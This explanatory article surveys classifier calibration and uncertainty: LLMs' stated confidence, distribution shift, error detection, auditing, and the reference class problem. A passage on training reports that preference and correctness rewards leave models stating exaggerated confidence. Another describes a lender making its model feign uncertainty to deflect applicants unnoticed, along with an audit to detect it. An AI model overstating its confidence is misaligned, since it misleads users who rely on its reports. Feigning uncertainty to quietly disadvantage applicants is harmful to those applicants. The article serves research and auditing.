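Accuracy affects the Brier score, so it is useful to compare each model's score with what it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time, so a constant 76% would have scored 0.182. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so its constant would have scored 0.143. Opus's stated confidence improved on its constant by more than Gemini's did. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 its constant would have scored.

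Judging confidence was probably easier on these questions than in ordinary classification. A quarter of them could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can recognise that kind of question and state 25% confidence, but a borderline patient message has no such obvious sign that it is hard to classify.

Ibrahim and Zaki's test is closer to everyday classification. In September 2026, they ran current models on 18 tasks with fixed labels, such as identifying emotions, hate speech or political ideology in text. The table gives the median over the 15 main tasks, using stated percentages:

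| Model | Calibration error (ECE) | Share of cases with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A developer who accepted every answer with at least 90% confidence would accept few mistakes from Fable 5.1 but many from Luna. The comparison between companies isn't quite even, because the OpenAI and Google models ran with little reasoning. More reasoning might have helped them, since in *ConfidenceBench* the Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting.

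A poorly calibrated model can still be good at detecting its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 0.233, yet its average accuracy across all coverages was the highest of any model, at 0.801 against 0.783 for Opus 5. That score partly reflects how often the model was right, but its ranking of answers by confidence was clearly useful. Such a model mainly needs its confidence scores corrected. Ibrahim and Zaki found that fitting a single temperature on three pilot tasks greatly improved the calibration of several cheap models on the other tasks.

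### What training does to confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, usually with log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then train it further to produce answers that people prefer, and this stage doesn't reward accurate probabilities. A rater who cannot check an answer may well prefer the one that sounds sure. Deußer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this training tended to worsen calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. But it also cites a 2023 study in which the stated confidence of preference-trained models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, so preference training may not harm both equally.

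Training for correct answers can have a similar effect. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model gets the same reward whether it states 60% or 99% confidence, so training doesn't correct exaggerated confidence. One solution is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward, so that exaggerating lowers the reward on average. Ibrahim and Zaki cite work published in 2026 in which Mehul Damani and colleagues rewarded reasoning models using a proper scoring rule. Ibrahim and Zaki also suggest that leading developers increasingly reward accurate self-assessment, which might explain the Claude models' results, but they have no direct evidence of how those models were trained.

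Developers can also retrain a finished model on examples of better confidence statements. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this retraining cut calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of problem and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The confidence score in these results was the average stated confidence of the answers that agreed. The tests included competition mathematics, so the results are only indirect evidence about classification.

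### Models that output probabilities instead of text

A model can also be built to return probabilities instead of text. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, which it calls a decision model. Jev takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions but has not published the method.

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets. Over the 22 datasets where it had to choose one option, its pooled calibration error was only 0.028. When sorting bank customers' queries into 77 classes, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half where it was most confident. But Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model, did nearly as well when they read its probabilities from letter codes. Averaged over 33 datasets, the calibration error was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for a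 smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. A developer with access to the token probabilities therefore doesn't always need a special kind of model.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated on a particular task. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, Jev had a median error of 0.157, better than 16 of the 19 language models. But when judging empathy in messages of emotional support, it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of cases and was right on only 38% of those. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared models' probabilities that a search result was relevant with human assessors' judgments, and found that none of the models it tested, including Jev, was calibrated.

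In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (October 2026) tested the idea on medical images. They trained two versions of the same model on the same 23,558 cases. One wrote its answer as text, and the other returned a probability for each listed answer. For the text version, they calculated how likely the model was to write each possible answer and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Task | Calibration error, text version | Calibration error, decision version |
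|---|---|---|
| Naming the tissue, organ or disease | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating heart function or a retinal score | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two versions were about equally accurate on every task except counting, where the text version's counts were off by 2.1 cells on average and the decision version's by 2.5. The decision version's 0.04 for counting also looks better than it should, because it includes 75 easier counts that the text version's figure leaves out.

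The improvement in calibration is large, but the output format may not explain all of it. The decision version had an extra trained component and learned from 155,729 separate targets, since each X-ray provided up to 14 yes-or-no answers, while the text version got one answer per case. The text version's probabilities were also reconstructed, and it was never trained to produce them. Temperature scaling might have corrected part of their error.

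The evidence on finding mistakes is more mixed. On chest X-rays, the average selective risk fell from 0.247 to 0.013, but that figure also depends on each version's accuracy. By one measure, accuracy varied more between confidence levels for the text version (0.078 against 0.010). Tang and Chen tested both versions only on images from the same sources as the training data, and they say the results are not evidence that the model is ready for clinical use.

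## Do uncertainty estimates survive new conditions and hostile inputs?

Most of the calibration and ranking figures so far come from test data that resemble the data the classifier learned from. A hospital using the classifier may later buy a new scanner, admit different patients or see a disease that isn't among the classifier's classes. The confidence scores can then go wrong without visible signs, because the classifier still returns a class and a percentage for every input.

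### Why strange inputs can get high confidence

Softmax compares the known classes only with one another, so a class can get the highest probability without fitting the input, as in the example of the bug on the envelope. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels that is given a picture of a screwdriver. Calibrating the classifier on more cows and camels doesn't help, because it still can't answer "neither".

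Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common kind of network almost always becomes highly confident far from its training data. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged, so the network divides the possible inputs into regions where every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two logits almost always grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling only increases the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence, and a temperature of 2 doubles it.

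Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so a photograph can only be so far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't give the confidence for any particular odd picture. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence far from the data, which worked well with little loss of accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability exceeds that of every other class very far from the data. Both methods target very distant inputs, but an unknown disease on an otherwise ordinary scan may be quite close to the training data.

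### Three kinds of change

It helps to separate three changes that people often lump together as distribution shift, because they damage different things:

| What changes | Calibration | Ranking of likely errors | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images, such as after a change of scanner | Usually gets worse, often through overconfidence | Often gets worse, but may hold up | May defer far too many or too few cases |
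| The class frequencies, such as a rarer disease | Wrong by an amount that developers can calculate | Can change even if the ranking by disease risk doesn't | Need to move |
| The classes, such as a new disease | Any confidence is too high, because every answer is wrong | Works only if the new cases get low scores | Catch only the new cases with low scores |

Class frequencies can change with the season or with how a hospital selects its patients, and this changes how often a prediction is right. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 80% of diseased cases and clears 90% of healthy ones wherever it is used. If half of the patients are ill, a "diseased" prediction is right 89% of the time and a "healthy" prediction 82% of the time. If one in ten is ill, those figures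 become 47% and 98%.

Developers can correct for this if they know how common the disease is locally:

$$\text{new odds of disease} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease among the new patients}}{\text{odds of disease among the old patients}}$$

In the example, the factor is 1/9, so a stated 90% chance of disease becomes 50% and a stated 50% becomes 10%. The order of the patients by risk stays the same, but the classifier is now most likely to misread the scans it used to give 90%. A hospital that kept deferring scans with a stated chance near 50% would therefore review the wrong ones. The formula assumes that diseased scans look the same in both places, and that healthy ones do too. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early tumours in the gullet, names recalibration, the decision rule and the measurement of performance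 as the stages where a change in frequencies matters most.

### From corrupted photographs to real changes

The reference study on changed images is from 2019. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested methods on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error for a middling corruption (the median) and for a bad one (the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceeded):

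| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling got much worse because it applies one temperature, chosen on clean images, to every input. On ad-click data, it was worse than no correction (a median error of 0.113 against 0.097). Ensembles held up best on the photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

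New classes were harder still. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 new ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Artificial blur doesn't represent a real change of scanner well, and networks have improved since. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, including different mammography scanners, hospitals and wildlife camera locations. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, were clearly better calibrated after the change than models trained from scratch. Combining three of them in an ensemble helped further. Applying temperature scaling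 to each member before averaging their predictions worked best overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. For single models, this improved calibration after a real change in conditions, even for medical scans, but often made it worse on familiar images. With temperature scaling, this is probably because a single temperature can only make the model more cautious on all images at once. For ensembles, adding the textures often harmed calibration instead, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

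### Thirty months of malware

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied malware classification, where the data keep changing. Writers of malicious software keep altering it, partly to avoid detection, and harmless apps change too. The researchers trained classifiers on 67,953 Android apps from 2021, ran them on later apps month by month, and reported results for 30 months up to December 2024. They also updated the classifiers every month with 400 newly labelled apps.

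The study compared 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score. The F1 score, which measures how well a classifier detects malware, fell for all 16, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. In 13 of them, the confidence score also got worse at ranking wrong predictions below correct ones. The choice of confidence score mattered a lot even when the predictions were identical. For one classifier, the softmax score had an AUROC for errors of 0.64 in the first six months and 0.65 in the last six. The AUROC of a score based on how badly an app fitted its nearest labelled neighbours fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

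Another score measured how far each input was from the average training example of each class. The 1% of answers it ranked as most confident were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical error rate for all answers. The method assumes that errors lie far from the known examples, but malware that resembles a harmless app lies close to them.

Herzog and colleagues also reset each score's threshold every month to the level that would have referred an average of 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous six months. That quota averaged 11.7% of the new apps. Thirteen of the scores referred a smaller share, but one referred 23.6%, which would double the analysts' work. All the scores did better than random selection, but none had more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least confident answers.

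In nine of the 16 cases, F1 was lower on the apps that the classifier kept than on all the apps. The drop looks worse than it is because F1, like balanced accuracy in the fundus study, can fall when a system defers positive cases that it had classified correctly.

Accuracy fell steadily only on this dataset. On some older ones the classifiers held steady or improved, but the ranking could still fail. On one older dataset, a classifier that received 50 new labels a month gained 1.8 points of F1 a month while its AUROC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, a decline that a developer who watched only F1 would have missed.

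### An X-ray classifier at a new hospital

Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes its conditions all at once. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks classified each of up to 12 findings separately as present or absent.

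The networks still ranked patients by risk fairly well. One network's average AUROC for disease was 0.857 at the original hospital and 0.824 at Stanford on the same eight findings. Its average was higher in Hanoi than at the original hospital (0.893 versus 0.829 on ten findings), probably because panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi X-rays more accurately.

The thresholds did much worse. At Stanford, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that this network detected fell from 42% to under 1%, or about one of 121. Its AUROC for oedema was still 0.83, so the scores had kept much of their order, but almost all the scores for oedema cases had dropped below the old threshold. For other findings, detection rose. The second network detected 70% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), up from 50%. This failure is milder than the one in the fundus study, where a new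 camera left no usable ranking.

Chapagai and colleagues also looked for ways to predict individual errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false. Confidence, measured by the distance from the threshold, was the most reliable predictor of errors, with a modest but useful AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's reported findings cut the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

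Many systems also show a heat map of the areas that influenced the decision, on the assumption that a doctor will notice if the network relied on the wrong area. Adding a measure of how concentrated the map was on the chest never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011, and for one network it made error detection in Hanoi worse. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but with fewer in Hanoi.

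### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is a separate detector that rejects inputs unlike the training data. Most detectors use the classifier's own uncertainty or the distance between an input's features and those of known examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be uncertain whether a blurred picture shows a cow or a camel, even though it was trained on both. It also keeps mainly the information that separates its classes, so a screwdriver's features may be close enough to a camel's that the detector accepts it. Li and colleagues find that using larger models, adding data and combining the two measures don't remove these errors.

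Detectors also raise false alarms. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs. Suppose ten of 10,000 scans show an unknown disease and the detector catches eight of them. It will also reject about 500 ordinary scans, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. Staff who see such alarms every day may well start to ignore them.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object to letting the detector decide alone, since it may reject scans that are easy to classify. They give unfamiliarity its own logit and include it in the softmax with the known classes. This method did better than a separate yes-or-no detector on several ImageNet tests, but it depends on a decent measure of unfamiliarity.

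### Recalibrating on local data

Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals reset the thresholds on a sample of their own labelled cases before using a system. This may recover most of the lost performance if the system still ranks cases well, as it did for oedema at Stanford, but no threshold will help much if the ranking is poor.

*ShiftGuard* gives some idea of how many labels this takes, though it tested only ordinary CIFAR-10 images and so provides no evidence about shift. Its threshold had to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with a statistical guarantee for new images from the same source. With entropy as the score, the classifier could accept 71% of the test images with 250 labelled images for calibration, and 85% with 1,000.

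The study also combined confidence and entropy with the distance from the average features of the predicted class. This lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881. The 5,000 images ranked most reliable by entropy included eight errors, while the 5,000 ranked most reliable by the combined score included 34. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the combined score could guarantee the 5% limit. Distance might be more useful on unfamiliar images, but the study did not include any.

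Rare classes need far more data. The Stanford sample had 720 X-rays, but only 16 showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung), so a new threshold for that finding would rest on those few cases. Recalibration also fits the hospital only as it was when the sample was taken. In the malware study, even monthly updates failed to keep the number of referrals on target, although they used no labels.

### Auditing cases in use

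Hospitals can keep checking a sample of decisions against the correct diagnosis. The easiest cases to check are those a radiologist has already reviewed, but they don't show how well the classifier does on the rest. In the running example, the classifier was wrong on 70 of the 200 scans with the lowest confidence (35%) and on 30 of the other 800 (3.75%). If a new scanner caused confident mistakes that doubled the errors among those 800, a hospital that checked only the deferred scans might see no change. Herzog and colleagues similarly argue that, in malware detection, labels for the most uncertain apps do not provide a basis for estimating performance on the accepted ones.

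The audit therefore has to include a random sample of accepted cases, and a small sample can miss a problem. If the error rate among accepted scans doubled to 7.5%, a random audit of 100 of them would still have a 12% chance of finding four errors or fewer, which is about the number expected before the increase. The correct diagnoses needed to identify errors may also arrive months after the scans.

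The share of cases that the system defers can be measured immediately, without labels. A sudden change in this share is a good reason to investigate, but a steady share is only weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates still work. For one of the malware classifiers, the share deferred stayed very close to its quota over the 30 months, while the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

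### Altered and feigned confidence

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence score without changing the predicted label. Testing only whether labels withstand hostile inputs won't reveal this, so confidence scores need their own robustness tests. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that networks trained to resist hostile inputs also had more robust uncertainty estimates.

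The operator of a system may also have a motive to distort its uncertainty estimates. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model artificially uncertain about them, then subjects them to long reviews or extra demands until many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the manipulation. In a test on loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after.

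Feigned uncertainty can be detected because the model is right about the targeted people far more often than its confidence implies. In the proposed audit, an auditor supplies a reference dataset with known outcomes, and the lender runs its model on it. The audit groups the predictions by confidence and checks that confidence and accuracy roughly agree in every group. An overall average would obscure the gap. If 2% of applicants have confidence scores that are 30 points too low, this adds only 0.006 to the expected calibration error.

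A lender could report false scores, and even an honest one may not want to reveal its model. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a particular model, then proves that this model produced the scores and that every group passed. The auditor learns nothing else about the model.

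The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted people, and Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed such cases. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. Computing time is another obstacle for large models. The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for a large image network, or nearly four days for 1,000 photographs. The audit would also pass a lender whose model is uncertain about a group because the lender never collected enough data on it, although those applicants would face the same delays.

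## Is there one true probability that a given prediction is wrong?

Suppose a classifier gives 97% confidence to its answers on 10,000 medical scans, and 300 of those answers are wrong. The error rate is 3%, so the score is calibrated. But the classifier got 120 of the 1,000 scans from portable machines wrong (12%) and 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). For a patient with a portable scan, the risk of error is four times the stated 3%.

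The 12% is an average over a group, and the patient belongs to many other groups. If the patient is under 40, and the error rate for patients under 40 is 1%, it is unclear which figure to use as this patient's risk. The probability given to an individual depends on which group the statistics come from, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

### Choosing a group

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a well-known example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid to get in. Ten of the 1,000 are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he counts as a former scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (Taken literally, these numbers prove that Alfred paid, because nine scouts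 and two Canadians make 11 payers unless one person is in both groups. A few more payers would restore the puzzle.)

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. This favours 12% over 3% for the portable scan, since portable scans are a subset of all the scans. It doesn't help with Alfred, because neither group, scouts or Canadians, is a subset of the other, and the narrower group of Canadian scouts contains only him. The formal definition of error probability has the same problem, because it conditions on the exact scan, and this narrowest possible group has only one member.

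Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability either has a version of this problem or fails to explain why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Many philosophers had thought the problem affected only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek splits it into two parts. The first disappears if every probability is relative to some information. For example, a 3% chance of error given the confidence score doesn't contradict a 12% chance given the score and the type of machine. The second part remains, because the doctor still has to decide which probability to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues similarly that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem in medicine, since a doctor still needs to know which facts should constrain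 that belief.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

One might hope that a good enough model would find the right group automatically. But two models can be equally accurate and still give the same person different probabilities. Suppose metal implants also cause trouble, and the error rates with and without an implant happen to be 12% and 2% as well. Predictor A estimates the chance of error from the type of machine, and predictor B estimates it from whether the patient has an implant:

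| Type of scan | Scans | Classifier's errors | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, implant | 100 | 20 (20%) | 12% | 12% |
| Portable, no implant | 900 | 100 (11%) | 12% | 2% |
| Fixed, implant | 900 | 100 (11%) | 2% | 12% |
| Fixed, no implant | 8,100 | 80 (1%) | 2% | 2% |

Both predictors are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.0282, but for a patient with a portable scan and no implant, one gives a 12% chance of error and the other gives 2%.

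This happens with real medical models. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a 2012 comparison of three validated scores for the risk of heart disease. Guidelines recommended aspirin for patients at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might have received aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. The scores agreed more often for men than for women.

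In the scan example, the table settles the disagreement because it shows that predictions were wrong for 100 of the 900 scans in question. But a patient has many more characteristics than these two. If each yes-or-no characteristic splits the group in half, 14 of them divide 10,000 scans into groups with fewer than one scan on average. Roth and Tolbert disagree with a philosopher who argues that neural networks can sometimes avoid this problem because they learn from many features without overfitting. They point out that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person. This is strong evidence that training a network doesn't single out one correct group.

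### No guarantee for every input

A similar difficulty affects prediction sets, whose usual coverage guarantee holds only on average across inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) credit Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

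Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof that covers classifiers. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and a method guarantees that the set for every input contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the data are like. Then for any input $x_0$ that has no chance of appearing in the data, the average size of the set $C(x_0)$ must satisfy

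$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(x_0)| \ge (1-\alpha)K$$

With three classes and a 90% guarantee, the prediction set must contain at least 2.7 classes on average. That is no better than listing all three classes 90% of the time and none otherwise.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the scan $x_0$ is plainly normal. The second is identical except that this exact scan is equally likely to be normal, benign or malignant. In the second world, each class in a set adds one-third to the chance that the set contains the true class, so reaching 90% requires an average of 2.7 classes. The calibration data never include an exact copy of the scan, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method's sets must be just as large in the first.

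More data would not help, because none of it would include this scan. Getting around this requires an assumption, such as that similar scans have similar class probabilities. This is usually reasonable, but nobody can check it separately for every scan. The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as answers to a form with three yes-or-no questions, where a hospital can count the outcomes for each set of answers.

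Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% is a crude way to meet it. Misses would then affect 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this if it has to protect every possible group of that size. Methods can do better if they only have to protect a restricted collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another on chosen measurements.

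Researchers are still looking for useful compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) proposes a weaker target that a method can meet exactly with limited data and no assumptions about the data's distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives bounds on coverage for individual inputs that may fail for some inputs. The simplest such bound follows from the average alone. If prediction sets miss the true class 5% of the time overall, at most 10% of patients can have a miss rate of 50% or more, but the bound doesn't identify those patients.

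The probability of error is no easier to determine than the class. A classifier might have a 3% chance of misclassifying each scan, or it might be certain to misclassify 3% of scans and certain to classify the rest correctly, with no visible pattern. If each scan has one label, these two situations produce the same data. In the second situation, every true probability of error is either 0% or 100%, so an interval that is valid in both cannot be a narrow band around 3%.

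*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) derives from this a lower limit on the width of such intervals. By its formula, if the true chance of error is 3% for every scan, 95% confidence intervals that assume nothing about the data must average at least 30 percentage points in width, even with unlimited data. The limit applies even though the intervals need to be right only on average over scans, not for every patient.

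### Calibration in many groups at once

These results don't rule out guarantees for a chosen list of groups. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model's average prediction to be close to the observed frequency in every group on the list. The groups can overlap, and the developer can define them by the model's predictions, such as all scans given a 3% chance of error.

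The algorithm finds a group where the predictions are off, shifts them by the size of the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap times the group's share of cases. For example, if portable scans are 10% of cases, raising their predicted chance of error from 3% to 12% lowers the score by $0.1 \times 0.09^2 = 0.00081$. Since the score cannot fall below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop. The shifts also make the model more accurate, so the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy for fairness between the groups.

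The main obstacle is too little data, especially for rare groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves lower bounds on how many cases any method needs, even with a fairly short list of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration when predictions are made one after another. In the general case, the total error over $T$ predictions must grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average error takes about eight times as many predictions. The developer also has to put the right groups on the list, which is possible only if the groups can be identified from the data.

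Disagreement between two models can itself supply a missing group. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein used this idea in a procedure called Reconcile, which works as follows in the example:

1. Find the scans where the predictors differ substantially. Here these are the 900 portable scans without an implant and the 900 fixed scans with one.
2. Separate the scans where A's estimate is higher from those where B's is higher.
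3. Compare the larger group with the actual outcomes. At least one predictor must be wrong on average, because they can't both match the same error rate. (Here the groups are the same size, so either will do.)
4. Correct that predictor and repeat until substantial disagreements are rare.

B's estimate for portable scans without an implant rises from 2% to 11%, as does A's estimate for fixed scans with an implant. The two predictors now differ by less than one percentage point on every scan, and each has a lower Brier score than before. A hospital therefore never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally good models that disagree about many patients.

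Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases would take 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases, if the models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. These figures leave out constant factors, so the real requirement could be higher. Five points is also a wide margin for small probabilities, since a 1% and a 5% chance of error would count as agreement. By the same formula, agreement to within one point on 99% of cases would take about 9.5 million labelled cases.

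Researchers disagree about how much this solves. Chang and colleagues treat disagreement between models as equivalent to the reference class problem and conclude that Reconcile addresses both. They draw on the statistician Philip Dawid, who distinguished two ways of relating individuals to groups. One starts with group frequencies and requires choosing a group for each person. The other avoids that choice by starting with a prediction for each person and testing all the predictions against group frequencies. Dawid showed that, with unlimited data, any two sets of predictions that pass every such test must be essentially identical. Roth and Tolbert claim less, and say that the problem remains for any single individual.

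The example supports the more cautious view. After reconciliation, both predictors still give a 12% chance of error for the 100 portable scans of patients with implants. Since 20 of those answers were wrong, that figure is probably too low. Someone could add this group to the list, but with only 100 scans, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

### Two labels for the same input

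Part of the trouble is that each scan usually has only one label. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make progress when two independent labels are available. In its example, a model predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or it may be one of two biased coins that the model cannot tell apart. Two flips of the same coin can distinguish these possibilities, but a single flip can't.

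Suppose the biased coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time. Two flips of a fair coin are both heads 25% of the time. With a random choice between the biased coins, two heads come up $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41\%$ of the time. In general, the variance of the true probability among cases that the model cannot tell apart is

$$P(\text{both heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2$$

This is zero for the fair coin and 0.16 for the biased coins. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is the distance between the model's 50% and each biased coin's true probability.

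Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first of two labels for the same input, and then the second label given the first. If the first label improves the prediction of the second, the model was missing something about the input. If it doesn't, the remaining uncertainty is noise. They tested this method on photographs that many people had labelled, and found that it measured how much the model was missing better than several existing methods did.

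Paired labels also get around Barber's result. If every scan has an independent 3% chance that a label contradicts the classifier, two labels will both contradict it on only 0.09% of scans, whereas they will both contradict it on 3% of scans if that 3% is certain to produce a contradiction. But the labels have to be independent, and they aren't if both radiologists were trained to make the same mistake. Many outcomes also happen only once. A hospital can ask a second radiologist, but it can't observe twice whether a patient survives the next five years.

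### Probabilities that models construct

Another view is that there is no true value to find. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then converts the simplified version into a number. For example, doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably classed her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. Doctors who used different categories could have given her another number. Höltgen applies the same argument to gambling. The usual odds at roulette assume a fair wheel, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better than those odds.

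Some probabilities are still better than others. Höltgen considers them useful when, within each set of events that matter equally to the person deciding, they add up to the number of events that actually happen. If all errors cost the same, the 97% score passes this test, because it correctly implies 30 errors per 1,000 scans. But portable machines are often used for patients too ill to move, so suppose an error costs 2,000 on a portable scan and 500 on any other. The score implies 3 portable errors and 27 others, at a total cost of 19,500. The actual numbers are 12 and 18, at a total cost of 33,000.

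On this view, the mistake in the portable example is using one number for cases with different consequences, and it can be corrected without knowing the patient's true risk. That answer is practical for a hospital that makes thousands of decisions, but less satisfying for the patient, because calibration gives the number of errors without showing which predictions are wrong. Philosophers who believe in objective chances will also reject the claim that no true value exists. Roth and Tolbert leave open whether one does, and allow that tomorrow might have a 40% chance of rain even given everything observable today.

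### Disputed labels and missing classes

So far, the correct class has not been in doubt, but experts can disagree about it. Suppose that five radiologists look at a scan that the classifier calls normal. Three agree, and two see a benign growth. If the standard is the majority opinion, the classifier is right. If the standard is the opinion of one radiologist chosen at random, the classifier has a 40% chance of being wrong. Using a biopsy as the standard might give a different probability again. The scan and the classifier are the same in each case, so the error probability depends on what the hospital counts as the truth.

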